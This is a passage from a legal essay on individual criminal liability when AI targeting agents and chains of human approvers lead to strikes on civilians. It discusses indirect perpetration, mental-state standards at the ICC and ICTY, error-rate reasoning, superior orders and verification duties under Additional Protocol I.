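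This depends on Coco's explicit assumption that corrupting data can count as an "attack". A court that tied the attack to the moment of launch might well reject that assumption. The data officer's lawyers would also point out that he only edited a record, and that the analyst, the commander and the operator each made their own decisions afterwards. Scholars also disagree about how to classify the specialist. Elliot Winter and Jonathan Kwik agree with Coco, while Marco Sassòli thinks such a person commits the crime indirectly.

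In the chain with no deceiver, direct perpetration fails because nobody intended to attack a civilian or a civilian building. Gaeta's argument implies that the operator, and perhaps the commander, performed the act of attacking, but they believed the target was an ammunition depot. There is therefore no principal and no accessory.

### Acting through another person

Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime alone, together with others, or "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The textbook example of the last is a doctor who hands a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is medicine. The nurse gives the injection, but the doctor commits the murder, and lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent.

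Several scholars would put an AI system in the nurse's place. Coco lists Jens David Ohlin, Sassòli, Winter, and Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch among those who think this mode of liability suits crimes committed through AI. The wording partly supports them, since a machine is certainly not criminally responsible.

Coco objects that the Statute requires another person for indirect perpetration, and an AI system isn't one. The system is simply an instrument, unlike a tricked nurse, who is a person used like one. Coco would therefore convict the human as a direct perpetrator.

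Coco's argument seems stronger. Under the phrase "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", the other party need not be guilty but must still be a person. Article 22 of the Statute also requires judges to read the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and it would be odd for them to read the rules on who commits those crimes much more loosely. But as Coco says, the choice matters little, because the human is a principal either way.

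The dispute may not arise in an approval chain. The data officer deceived a human operator, who used the agent as a weapon. A court could convict the data officer of attacking through the operator without deciding what an AI system is. It also wouldn't have to decide whether editing a record is an attack, because the operator launched one. If the army had automated every step after the database, there would be no deceived human, and the prosecutor would need Coco's argument about direct perpetration. The added automation would make the data officer harder to convict for the same act.

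The data officer's best defence is probably that he didn't control what happened. ICC judges distinguish principals from accessories largely by whether they controlled the crime, and he could say that he planted a false record and could only hope the others would act on it. The prosecution would reply that he controlled the others because he knew the record was false and they didn't, which is also how the doctor controls the nurse. Experiments on automation bias would help the prosecution, because they suggest that someone who plants a false record can reasonably expect others to accept it. If the operator had noticed the washing line and stopped the strike, the data officer might still be guilty of an attempt.

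Once the data officer is a principal, others can be accessories. A colleague who lent him a password, knowing what it was for, could be guilty of aiding the attack. The deceived approvers would remain innocent. In the chain with no deceiver, the approvers are also innocent, and there is no principal to convict.

### Control of an organisation

In 1963, the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin proposed an explanation of how a leader can commit crimes through subordinates who know what they are doing. He had Adolf Eichmann's part in the Holocaust in mind. He argued that the people who carry out orders in a large criminal organisation are replaceable. If one guard refuses to kill, another will do it, so the leader can rely on the result without deceiving or threatening anyone. Roxin regarded both the guard and the leader as principals.

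Coco traces the theory's first appearance at the ICC to a 2008 decision in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The judges required a hierarchical organisation, control over it by the accused, and nearly automatic compliance with his orders. But in 2014 the trial court found no proof that Katanga's militia worked this way or that he controlled it to that degree, and convicted him only as an accessory.

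The ICC has since convicted commanders of crimes they committed through their troops. The ICC (2019) convicted Ntaganda of some crimes he committed himself and others he committed jointly with other leaders through their soldiers. According to the judgment, instructors in his militia taught recruits that the Lendu, an ethnic group, were the enemy, including civilians, and the recruits sang songs about killing them. Commanders' orders often used a phrase that the soldiers understood to mean attacking all the Lendu and looting their property. In 2021 the court also convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, of crimes he committed through the soldiers of his brigade. Appeals judges upheld both convictions.

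The data officer doesn't fit this theory, because he controls a database and not an army. A better candidate would be a commander who designs the chain, wants the district emptied and never falsifies a record. He lets the database go years without an update, allows 20 seconds for each target and transfers any analyst who asks for new images. He doesn't know about the caretaker or who will start the agent on a given day. He only knows that the system will keep hitting buildings where people live, and he wants it to.

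Roxin's idea of replaceable people describes this chain quite well, because if one analyst objects, the next will probably sign. But the ICC cases concern soldiers who knowingly obeyed criminal orders, while these approvers receive no such orders and don't know that they are taking part in a crime. A prosecutor would have to argue that automatic approval can take the place of automatic obedience. This argument would be new, and the defence could reply that each approver had the power to refuse, which is the reason for having approvers. Roxin also limited his theory to organisations that operate outside the law. The ICC hasn't adopted this condition, which most armies and hospitals would not meet.

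The theory also has critics inside the court, including Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert, who argued in 2012 that it has no basis in Article 25 because it replaces the accused's influence over real people with a relationship to an abstract organisation. Her objection would strengthen as AI agents replaced staff. If one piece of software replaces ten analysts, the commander acts through fewer people, and a prosecutor might do better to treat the whole system as the commander's weapon.

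This commander could face a simpler charge. Since he deliberately keeps the approvers ignorant, a court could treat them as innocent agents, like the nurse. The theory of organisational control would be most useful if some of the approvers had guessed what he was doing and signed anyway.

No version of the theory works without the commander's purpose. A commander who cut the review to 20 seconds because he was short of staff may control the organisation completely, but he isn't using it to attack civilians.

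### Ordering and planning

The ICTY could also convict people who planned or ordered a crime. Planning means designing criminal conduct that someone later carries out, and one person can plan alone. Ordering means using a position of authority to instruct another person to commit a crime. The Rome Statute includes ordering but has no general provision on planning, so the ICC could convict a planner only under another mode of liability, such as taking part in a common plan.

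The leading case concerns Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician. The trial judges convicted him of planning, instigating and ordering crimes that included unlawful attacks on civilians, according to an ICTY summary. The news agency SENSE reported that the appeals judges cleared him of crimes in a few places but upheld most of the convictions, including the one for the attack on the village of Ahmići on 16 April 1993. That attack killed more than 100 people.

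In *Prosecutor v. Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez* (2004), the ICTY's appeal judges held that a person who plans or orders an act can be criminally responsible without wanting a crime to happen, if they are aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit one in carrying out the plan or order. Earlier that year, in the case of the Bosnian Croat officer Tihomir Blaškić, they had rejected a lower standard under which awareness of any risk would be enough. They reasoned that this standard would make every commander who gives an order a criminal, because all commanders know that violations are possible. It would also make every commander who uses AI a criminal, since all of them know that software makes mistakes.

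Ordering a crime requires a human recipient. A commander who types a target into an agent hasn't ordered anyone, and a court would more naturally say that he directed the attack himself. If he tells an operator to start the agent, he has given an order, but he is liable for ordering only if the operator then commits a crime. An operator who honestly believes the target is a depot may not have committed one. Coco reports that the German scholar Kai Ambos considers ordering a form of acting through another person. If so, the commander could be liable even if the operator is innocent.

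The data officer can't be guilty of ordering unless he has authority over someone in the chain. He could be guilty of planning at a court like the ICTY, because he designed the attack that the others carried out. If the commander were the deceiver, knew about the caretaker and told the operator to start the agent, ordering would also describe what he did, but acting through the operator would describe it more accurately.

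With no deceiver, criminal responsibility depends on what the commander knew. Suppose he had read in an audit that one record in ten was out of date, and his list had 50 buildings. If the errors were spread at random, the chance of at least one wrongly listed building would be more than 99%. But the ICTY's test concerns the likelihood of a crime, and he would have foreseen only a mistake. A prosecutor could argue that going ahead with such a list was itself reckless enough to be a crime, and the ICTY's case law on attacks against civilians might allow that argument. If it succeeded, the commander would be a principal, and the analyst and the legal adviser could be his accessories if they had read the audit too. In the original chain nobody gave him such a figure, so ordering fails as a basis for liability, as does every other route.

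## What an approver must have known or intended

In the original military chain, no approver is guilty as a principal because all six believed the building was an ammunition depot. If one of them had believed something slightly different, the same signature might have been a war crime, though courts differ on what that belief would have to be.

Criminal lawyers distinguish four main states of mind. A person acts with purpose if they want the harm, and with knowledge if they don't want it but are practically sure it will follow. They are reckless if they see a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway, and negligent if they fail to see a risk that a reasonably careful person would have seen. The data officer could be in any of these states.

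| Mental state | What the data officer thinks | Enough for attacking civilians at the ICC? | Enough at the ICTY? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants the caretaker dead and leaves the depot on the list | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | He has nothing against the caretaker but is sure the strike will hit his home | Probably | Yes |
| Recklessness | He sees the four-year-old date, suspects that someone has moved in and signs anyway | No | Yes |
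| Negligence | He never looks at the date, though a competent data officer would | No | No |

Many European countries use *dolus eventualis*, a category close to recklessness. In a study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Bo and colleagues describe it as foreseeing that a harm is likely and either accepting it or being indifferent to it. A data officer who saw the old date but sincerely trusted that the building was still a depot might be reckless without having accepted anyone's death.

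### Near certainty at the ICC

ICC judges at first read Article 30 in a way that favoured prosecutors. In 2007, before the trial of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, they held that a person could intend a crime by seeing a risk of it and accepting the result. If the risk was substantial, they would infer acceptance from the person's decision to go ahead. If it was low, the prosecutor had to show that the person had clearly accepted it.

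Other judges rejected this reading two years later in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had fought in the Central African Republic. The International Criminal Court (2009) held that an unwanted consequence counts as intended only if the accused is aware that it is virtually certain, meaning that it will follow unless something unexpected prevents it. The judges pointed out that Article 30 refers to a consequence that "will occur", not one that "may occur". They also noted that drafts of the treaty had defined recklessness until a working group at the Rome conference deleted the definition. The evidence against Bemba fell short of the court's standard, so the judges refused to send him to trial as a joint perpetrator, although he later stood trial as a superior.

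At Lubanga's trial, the International Criminal Court (2012) accepted that recklessness was not enough. But the majority made the standard less clear by describing knowledge of a future consequence as awareness of a risk, while still requiring the accused to be aware that the consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". On appeal, the International Criminal Court (2014) said that the trial judges should have avoided the word "risk" but had not departed from Article 30, and confirmed that the standard is virtual certainty. Greipl (2023) reports in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* that most scholars also read Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty, though some would include certain kinds of conscious risk-taking.

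This standard would probably acquit Coco's general, who sent a weapon into a city although it had mistaken civilians for fighters before. He would have to be almost sure that the weapon would make the same mistake again, and a few earlier errors show only a risk. Coco expects such certainty to be hard to prove in AI cases, because the systems can behave in ways their users don't expect.

It isn't entirely settled whether near certainty is enough for the crime of attacking civilians, which the Statute says a person must commit "intentionally". In 2008, judges in the Katanga case suggested that this crime is primarily about purpose. SIPRI treats near certainty as enough, but notes a debate about whether "intentionally" requires the same intent as the general rule in Article 30.

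Greipl considers a soldier who wants to kill a wounded enemy and sends an unpredictable AI weapon to do it. Under most national laws he is a murderer if the victim dies, even if he thought the weapon would probably fail, just as a bad shot who fires to kill is a murderer if he happens to hit. But Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge, and a minority of scholars conclude that even someone who wants a death must be practically certain of causing it. On that reading, a less predictable weapon would give the soldier a better defence. That result would be absurd, and most scholars reject the reading.

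### Recklessness at the ICTY

The ICTY interpreted a different text, Additional Protocol I of 1977. This treaty makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Red Cross commentary on it says that this term covers a person who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The term does not cover ordinary negligence.

The tribunal adopted this view in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo while their snipers and gunners killed civilians. The trial judges held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and the appeals judges agreed in 2006. They repeated the rule in 2008 in the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general whose troops shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik.

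A prosecutor in an AI case could cite both judgments, but they offer less support than they seem to. The trial judges found that Galić's campaign was meant to terrorise the people of Sarajevo, and that the attack on Dubrovnik's Old Town was deliberate. Neither conviction depended on carelessness about the evidence by a commander who sincerely believed he was hitting a military target. A court dealing with a bad database would apply the ICTY's rule to a kind of case that the tribunal mentioned in principle but rarely had to decide.

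### Knowledge divided among several people

Suppose the data officer has noticed that the depot's record is four years old. The analyst has read that civilians in the district often move into abandoned military buildings. The operator has seen washing on a line behind the depot and assumes it belongs to soldiers. Anyone who knew all three facts would be almost sure that a civilian lived there, but each of them knows only one.

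A court can't add their knowledge together, because it judges each defendant separately. The data officer might be reckless if the date worried him, but the analyst and the operator seem to have had no particular reason for alarm. Some national courts have combined what different employees knew to convict a company, but that doesn't make any one employee guilty.

An AI agent might have all three facts in its files, which would help an investigator but wouldn't make any of the approvers aware of them. If the agent had displayed the facts together on the operator's screen, the prosecutor would have a much better case, but would still need to show that the operator read them. An email from the analyst to the data officer could be even better evidence, especially if the data officer replied.

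Manuals and legal reviews can also help prove what a person knew. Suppose a commander has read the agent's manual, which says that troops should use the agent only where there are no civilians, and then uses it in a town. SIPRI suggests that courts could treat this departure from approved use as evidence of intent or knowledge. The evidence would be strong against the commander, who chose the place, but not against an analyst who never saw the manual.

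### Wilful blindness

An approver who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it is wilfully blind, which the law in many countries treats as a form of knowledge. In a 2011 patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must both believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

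A commander who hears that an audit of the target database has gone badly, and tells his staff not to send it to him, would probably meet both conditions. One who never wonders whether the database is accurate would meet neither, even if he should have wondered. The doctor in the hospital chain doesn't look up the heart drug's maximum dose, but she isn't wilfully blind either, because she has no suspicion to avoid confirming.

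Scholars disagree about whether wilful blindness counts as knowledge at the ICC. Article 30 defines knowledge of a circumstance as "awareness that a circumstance exists", and someone who only suspects that a civilian lives in the depot is arguably not aware of it. The judges' strictness about consequences suggests that they might also refuse to accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge. They could, however, infer actual knowledge from the avoidance, since people who refuse to open an audit usually have a fairly good idea of what is in it.

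Software makes this kind of avoidance easy. Suppose the commander asks engineers to remove the age of each record from the approval screen because the warnings slow everyone down. The analysts who use the new screen don't know how old the records are, but the commander may be wilfully blind. His request to the engineers could be the most important document in the case.

### A one percent error rate

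Suppose that 1% of the targets the agent proposes are wrong, that each wrong target is a civilian building, and that the army approves and strikes 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent of one another, the probability that every target is right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.00004. The probability of at least one wrong strike is therefore

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996.

If an approver signs 1,000 targets and each is 99% likely to be right, ten strikes would be wrong on average. A prosecutor could then truthfully say that the approver was nearly sure to hit civilians, even though the approver could truthfully say that he was nearly sure about each target.

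The result depends on how many targets one person approves. If 1% of targets are wrong, an analyst who approves 20 has an 18% chance of approving at least one wrong target, and that chance reaches 99% after 459 approvals. At the 10% error rate that Israeli insiders reported for Lavender, it would reach 99% after 44.

The prosecutor could argue that a killer doesn't need to know who the victim will be. A man who leaves a bomb in a crowded market intends to kill, even though he can't say whom. The Lubanga appeal partly supports this argument. Lubanga and his allies had agreed to build an army that could control the Ituri region, and the army recruited children under 15. The International Criminal Court considered whether this crime was virtually certain to follow from the plan as a whole, not whether Lubanga was certain about any particular child.

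The defence could reply that Lubanga's group knew at the time that it was recruiting children. It could also argue that each strike is a separate attack, and that the approver must know that the object of that particular attack is civilian. An approver who thinks there is a 99% chance that the object is military doesn't know that it is civilian. And if being nearly certain that a large number of acts will cause some harm always amounted to intending that harm, a government that opens a motorway would intend the deaths of drivers who later crash on it. In a 2012 article on statistical knowledge, the American legal scholar Kenneth Simons argued that someone who knows that a large activity will harm somebody is usually much less culpable than someone who knows that an act will harm a particular person.

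A court should probably describe the risk in the way that matches the decision the accused made. An analyst who examines one target at a time decides whether to accept a 1% risk each time. A commander who signs a list of 1,000 targets, or decides that a 1% error rate is good enough, makes a decision about all of them, so it would be artificial to judge him on one target. Splitting the list into 50 lists of 20 shouldn't change this, because he would still foresee the same ten wrong strikes.

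Even so, his near certainty that the army will make mistakes is different from a decision to attack civilians. If he would remove the ten wrong targets on learning which they were, the error rate is better evidence of recklessness than of intent. Recklessness could be enough for the ICTY but probably not for the ICC.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, which may be false. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has loaded last year's database. If they have, all 1,000 targets are wrong, and otherwise all of them are right. Each target still has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the chance of at least one wrong strike is now also 1%. A prosecutor who relies on the calculation would need an expert to explain where the errors come from.

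### When the approver has been told the error rate

An approver who has never heard of the error rate may be negligent, but is not reckless unless he has some other reason to see the danger. Once someone tells him, whether he is reckless depends on whether he was justified in taking the risk. There is no agreed maximum error rate, and SIPRI leaves open whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate.

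It may be easier to ask how much work it would have taken to reduce the risk. Suppose opening a target's folder takes one minute and reveals half the errors. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 17 hours of staff time and prevent five wrong strikes on average. A commander who knew this and skipped the check to save 17 hours would be hard to defend. If no further check was possible and human analysts without the agent made more mistakes, accepting the 1% risk might be reasonable.

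He might also have been told more than the average error rate. Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 records are recent and all correct, while the other 20 are at least three years old and half of them are wrong. The overall error rate is still 1%, but the depot's four-year-old record has a 50% chance of being wrong. Anyone who knows these figures and sees the date can't reasonably rely on the average. If he approves the strike without checking, he is very likely reckless, though a 50% chance is far below the virtual certainty that the ICC requires.

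### Inferring intent from misses

Prosecutors rarely find a written order to kill civilians, so judges often have to infer what a commander intended from what his weapons hit. The ICTY's most disputed attempt concerned Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose artillery shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995, during an offensive against the breakaway Serb region. The trial judges compared where shells had landed with the locations of the military targets they could identify. They accepted that shells landing within 200 metres of such a target had been aimed at it, and treated those landing farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack on the towns. In 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

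The appeals judges acquitted Gotovina in 2012 by three votes to two. All five agreed that the trial judges had been wrong to adopt the 200-metre standard, because they had not linked it to any evidence about how accurate the guns were. The majority thought that they could not uphold the finding of unlawful shelling without the standard, and that some of the distant shells might have been aimed at moving military targets. The dissenters thought that other evidence still supported the finding, including Gotovina's order to put the towns under artillery fire.

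With an AI weapon, the court might have a tested error rate, which was missing in Gotovina's case. If tests had shown a 1% error rate, about ten wrong strikes in 1,000 would be unsurprising. If errors were independent, the chance of 25 or more would be less than one in 10,000, so a court could reasonably conclude that something other than bad luck was responsible. But the cause might be a type of building that wasn't in the tests, or a commander who had lowered the confidence required for a strike, and the court couldn't determine which from the number of wrong strikes alone.

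The kind of mistake may reveal more about intent. If most of the wrong strikes hit bakeries and water stations, or if somebody had deleted the no-strike list the week before, an accident would be much harder to believe. Settings and change logs could therefore be better evidence of intent than a map of where the weapons landed, if the army kept those records.

### Heller and Bo on human and machine mistakes

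Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued in a 2023 article that autonomous weapons create a worrying responsibility gap only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the sincere belief that it is an enemy tank isn't a war criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. A machine's mistake can likewise be no crime, but Heller expects the gap to be smaller with machines, because they lack the fear, anger and biases that lead people to misidentify targets.

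Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), replies that nobody can make this comparison cleanly, because armies mostly combine people and software. People choose the training data and decide what a target looks like, and the software influences which targets other people see and accept. When a strike goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether the mistake came from a person or the software. Few statistics also exist on how often human targeting goes wrong, and an error rate from tests may not hold in a new place or against a different enemy.

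Bo also does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. She cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. The specialist who estimates casualties may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure on them, while the commander believes he acted on good information. Bo argues that the word "mistake" can hide failures in how an organisation selects its targets, and that AI adds more places for such failures to occur.

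Heller is right about the individual approver. An analyst who sincerely and reasonably believes that a building is a depot is no guiltier because software suggested it. But Bo's argument describes approval chains better. The caretaker dies because of an outdated record, six human omissions and a machine that works as designed, so it would be pointless to ask whether the error was human or machine.

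A lower error rate also wouldn't necessarily mean fewer unpunished deaths. If human analysts select 1,000 targets and 2% are wrong, there will be 20 wrong strikes. If an AI system halves the error rate but lets the army strike five times as many targets, there will be 50.

AI could make some cases easier to prove. An army seldom knows how often a particular analyst is wrong, but it can measure an AI system's error rate before using it and tell the commander the result. A commander who has been told the error rate can hardly claim that he never thought about mistakes. This helps a prosecutor only if recklessness is enough for a conviction.

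### Proposals to punish reckless or negligent attacks

Bo expects that courts dealing with AI will have to pay more attention to whether people could foresee the risk of harm, and less to whether they wanted the harm. One way to do this would be to create a new war crime of recklessly attacking civilians. It would cover the data officer who suspected someone had moved into the depot, and the commander who knew half the old records were wrong. It wouldn't cover anyone in the original chain, because none of them saw a particular danger.

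Jens David Ohlin objected in 2013 to treating recklessness as a form of intent. Commanders often foresee that an attack on a military target may kill civilians nearby, and the law allows such attacks if the expected harm isn't excessive. If accepting that civilians might die counted as attacking them intentionally, that rule would seldom apply. The objection is a good one, but careful drafting could meet it by limiting the new crime to people who see a serious and unjustified risk that *the target itself* is civilian. An attack on a real ammunition depot with a caretaker next door would still fall under the rule on excessive harm.

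A more serious problem is that under a recklessness standard, being well informed increases a commander's legal risk. An audit he orders may create the evidence that convicts him, so he is safer staying ignorant. Treating wilful blindness as knowledge would cover a commander who avoids an audit because he suspects what it will show, but not one who never thinks of ordering it.

A negligence standard would remove this advantage and reach the original chain. The data officer signed that the database was up to date without reading a date, which looks like a clear failure to do his job. According to SIPRI, some countries already punish certain war crimes committed negligently. Under the ICC's Elements of Crimes, it is also enough that someone who recruits a child soldier "should have known" that the child was under 15. The court did not decide in Lubanga's case whether the Elements can lower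 the Statute's standard in this way, because the prosecutor had set out to prove actual knowledge.

Coco sees negligence as a possible way to hold people accountable for designing or deploying AI systems without enough caution. But it could lead mainly to convictions of the people at the end of the chain. Bo cites aviation research showing that people kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automation took over more of the flying. Experiments on automation bias also suggest that many conscientious people would miss the same errors. A fair negligence standard would therefore have to consider how much time and information the approver had. This would often protect the operator and expose the commander who set the pace to liability.

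Calling every careless approver a war criminal would also put the data officer in the same category as Galić, who received a life sentence. A separate offence similar to negligent homicide, with a much lower maximum sentence, would describe what he did more accurately. The case for punishing recklessness as a war crime is stronger, because a reckless approver knows that a civilian may be in danger and goes ahead anyway.

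Changing the law at the ICC would be slow, because an amendment to Article 30 would take effect only after seven-eighths of the member states had ratified it. States could add a new war crime to the Statute more easily, but it would bind only those that accepted it. A country could pass its own law much sooner, though that law would normally apply only to later attacks.

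## Relying on someone else's approval as a defence

Any approver in the military chain could answer an accusation by pointing to a colleague. The analyst can say the data officer had already certified the database, and the data officer can say the operator was going to look at the live video. International criminal law has no general defence of having trusted someone else. Trust matters mainly because it can lead a person to a false belief, which can mean they lacked the mental element of the crime.

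### Mistake of fact

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it "negates the mental element required by the crime". An analyst who believes that the depot is full of ammunition doesn't intend to attack a civilian building, whether his mistake came from a colleague, a database or his own carelessness. Clark, one of the Statute's drafters, says in his lecture *ICC Statute Article 32* (2017) that the article also covers ignorance. So an analyst who never wondered whether anyone lived in the depot is in the same position as one who wondered and reached the wrong answer.

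Clark thinks the mistake only has to be honest, and that the prosecutor must disprove it. Early drafts mentioned "unavoidable" mistakes, but negotiators dropped the word. Clark admits that some judges may still require the mistake to be reasonable, as many national laws do. Uganda's Penal Code, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Mistake of fact*, excuses only a belief that is "honest and reasonable".

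How well trust protects an approver therefore depends on the charge. If the crime requires intent or knowledge, as it usually does at the ICC, sincere trust protects the approver even if it was foolish, although the judges may not believe that foolish trust was sincere. If recklessness is enough for a conviction, as it was at the ICTY, the approver must also have been unaware of any serious and unjustified risk. In a manslaughter case against the doctor, where negligence may be enough, her trust in the dose table would have to be reasonable.

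Norwegian courts dealt with a similar claim after the Second World War. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Hauptsturmführer Oscar Hans* (1948) describes the case of an SS officer who led an execution squad in occupied Oslo. In mid-1944, a secret decree from Hitler let the German security police execute people without trial. Hans's superior, a lawyer named Fehlis, kept giving him written orders that described each prisoner as "sentenced".

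The trial court convicted Hans over the deaths of 36 Norwegians and sentenced him to death. It thought several things should have made him suspicious, including orders that named no court, and it stressed that he had never tried to find out whether the executions were legal. Norway's Supreme Court quashed the conviction in August 1947. One of its judges doubted that the trial court had understood that Hans couldn't be guilty of wilful murder merely because he *ought* to have known. Prosecutors could find no further evidence, and Hans went free.

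### Superior orders

The Nuremberg Charter and the ICTY's statute ruled out obedience to orders as a defence and let judges consider it only in sentencing. Article 33 of the Rome Statute is more lenient towards people accused of war crimes. It excuses someone who was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, as long as the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

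Unlike an order to kill prisoners, an order to start an agent with a list of ammunition depots is not manifestly unlawful. In *The Iranian School Strike*, Rona similarly thinks that a subordinate who "pushed the button" in the Minab attack would be liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful.

In the original chain, the operator doesn't need Article 33, because his mistake about the building already protects him. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, distinguishes orders that guide a subordinate from orders that coerce one, and argues that orders can excuse only in connection with a mistake of fact, a mistake of law or duress. The commander's order guides the operator by implying that somebody has checked the list. It probably doesn't put him under duress, which under the Statute requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm. A threat to his career would not be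 enough.

Article 33 can help a defendant who knows the facts but misjudges the law. Suppose the operator knows that the depot is empty, and the commander orders him to destroy it so that the enemy can't use it again. An operator may well be unsure whether an empty depot is still a lawful target, so the order would probably not be manifestly unlawful.

The article covers only orders from a government or a superior. A data officer's certificate isn't an order, and neither is a recommendation from software. If Israeli staff treated Lavender's list as an order, as insiders reported, the order legally came from the commanders who told them to treat it that way.

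### The Rendulic rule

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic led a German army's retreat from Finland into northern Norway. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so his forces removed most of the population of the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, roads and ports. The Soviet pursuit was much smaller than he had expected.

In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted Lothar Rendulic of the destruction in Finnmark, though they convicted him of other crimes in the same trial, known as the Hostage case. They accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might have been unnecessary. But they judged the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and decided that he could honestly have thought the destruction was urgently necessary.

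Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. Even if the rule is right, Rendulic's acquittal may have been wrong. Bones and Hatlehol (2024), in *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, argue that the judges did not consider all the available information, and point out that the main Nuremberg tribunal had found his superior, Alfred Jodl, guilty on the same facts 500 days earlier.

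The rule helps the commander in the military chain, because nothing he had seen suggested that the depot was empty. But in the same judgment, the judges said that an army commander could not ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that reached his headquarters, because his staff had sent them there "for his special benefit".

A modern headquarters receives far more data than anyone can read, so it would be absurd to treat a commander as knowing every record in a database. The judges' reasoning suggests that he should be treated as knowing the contents of an audit addressed to him, but not a date in one of several thousand folders unless someone included it in his briefing. The ICC might not treat him as knowing even what the audit said, because the Statute defines knowledge as awareness, and a report on his desk is only evidence that he read it.

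Many states have since accepted a version of the rule that is less generous to commanders. Gaudreau's survey of states' declarations on Additional Protocol I lists 13 countries that made statements about how commanders reach decisions. Britain's refers to information "reasonably available" to commanders at the time, which can include facts that a commander didn't know but could easily have found out. That could include the date on the depot's record, which was in a folder the commander could have opened.

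### Who has to verify the target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, people who "plan or decide upon an attack" must first do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Rona and *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, both treat the duty as customary law that binds the country anyway.

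According to Gaudreau, ten states have defined "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances. When Britain signed the Protocol, the only circumstances it specifically mentioned were those relevant to military success. The Red Cross warned that this reading could lead armies to ignore their humanitarian duties, and Britain later added humanitarian considerations to its definition.

The Protocol doesn't specify how senior a person must be to "plan or decide". Switzerland declared that the duties in Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above, because it feared putting too much responsibility on junior officers. The Red Cross commentary takes the opposite view, explaining that most delegations wanted the rule to cover even low-ranking officers who have to make serious decisions in close combat. Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005, and no other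 state in Gaudreau's survey set a minimum rank.

A person's role therefore seems to matter more than their rank. In the military chain, the commander decides on the attack, and the analyst helps plan it by choosing what to hit. The legal adviser is a harder case. Advising on a decision is different from making it, but if the army won't strike without the adviser's signature, the adviser has something close to a veto.

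The operator mainly carries out the attack, although choosing when to start the agent may count as deciding on it. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. That duty would probably apply to an operator who recognised the caretaker's home on the live video.

The reviewer and the data officer don't plan any particular attack, so Article 57 may not bind them. This is awkward because the data officer had the easiest check in the chain. His duty to read the date comes from his job.

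### Whether accepting an AI recommendation counts as verification

Commanders have long relied on sources whose workings they couldn't inspect, including informants. The Responsible Statecraft opinion piece *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* therefore goes too far when it argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing, because the officer can't inspect the reasons behind it.

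A better test is whether the system would probably have given a different answer if the target had been civilian. If the agent had studied a new image of the depot, and tests had shown that it could usually tell a home from an ammunition store, its recommendation would be evidence that the depot was a military target. If it only read the target database, it would have recommended the depot whether or not anyone lived there, so an analyst who accepted the recommendation would not have verified the target, however carefully they read it.

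Just Security argues that an army can't delegate legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm. That seems right, but software can still do some of the checking. Using software may also increase what the law requires, because a computer may finish in seconds a check that would take a person days. If a simple search could list every record more than a year old, an army that never ran it could hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

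Lack of time is a weaker excuse when the commander chose the pace. Rona points out that AI puts great pressure on the people who review its output, and that commanders add to that pressure when they want many targets quickly. A commander facing an imminent attack may have only seconds to check a target, but one who decides to strike 1,000 fixed buildings in a day, when he could have taken a week, created the shortage of time himself.

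### Relying on the legal adviser's clearance

The commander might say he signed the target list because the legal adviser had cleared it. But the clearance normally means only that the attack is lawful if the facts in the file are right. It gives him a reason to trust the legal conclusion, and almost no reason to believe the building still holds ammunition. Just Security makes the same point about Minab, where a legal review based on old data would not have exposed the error.

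His reliance on the legal conclusion would be reasonable if he had told the adviser everything relevant and the adviser was competent and free to say no. Even then, Article 32 doesn't excuse someone for wrongly believing that an act isn't a crime, whoever gave the advice. A mistake of law can excuse someone only if it negates the mental element or meets the conditions of Article 33.

In *Mistake of Legal Element, the Common Law, and Article 32*, Heller (2008) argues that this exception covers a mistake about the definition of a legal element in a crime. Clark gives the example of a man who takes property because he misunderstands the law and thinks the property is his. He isn't a thief, because he doesn't intend to take someone else's property.

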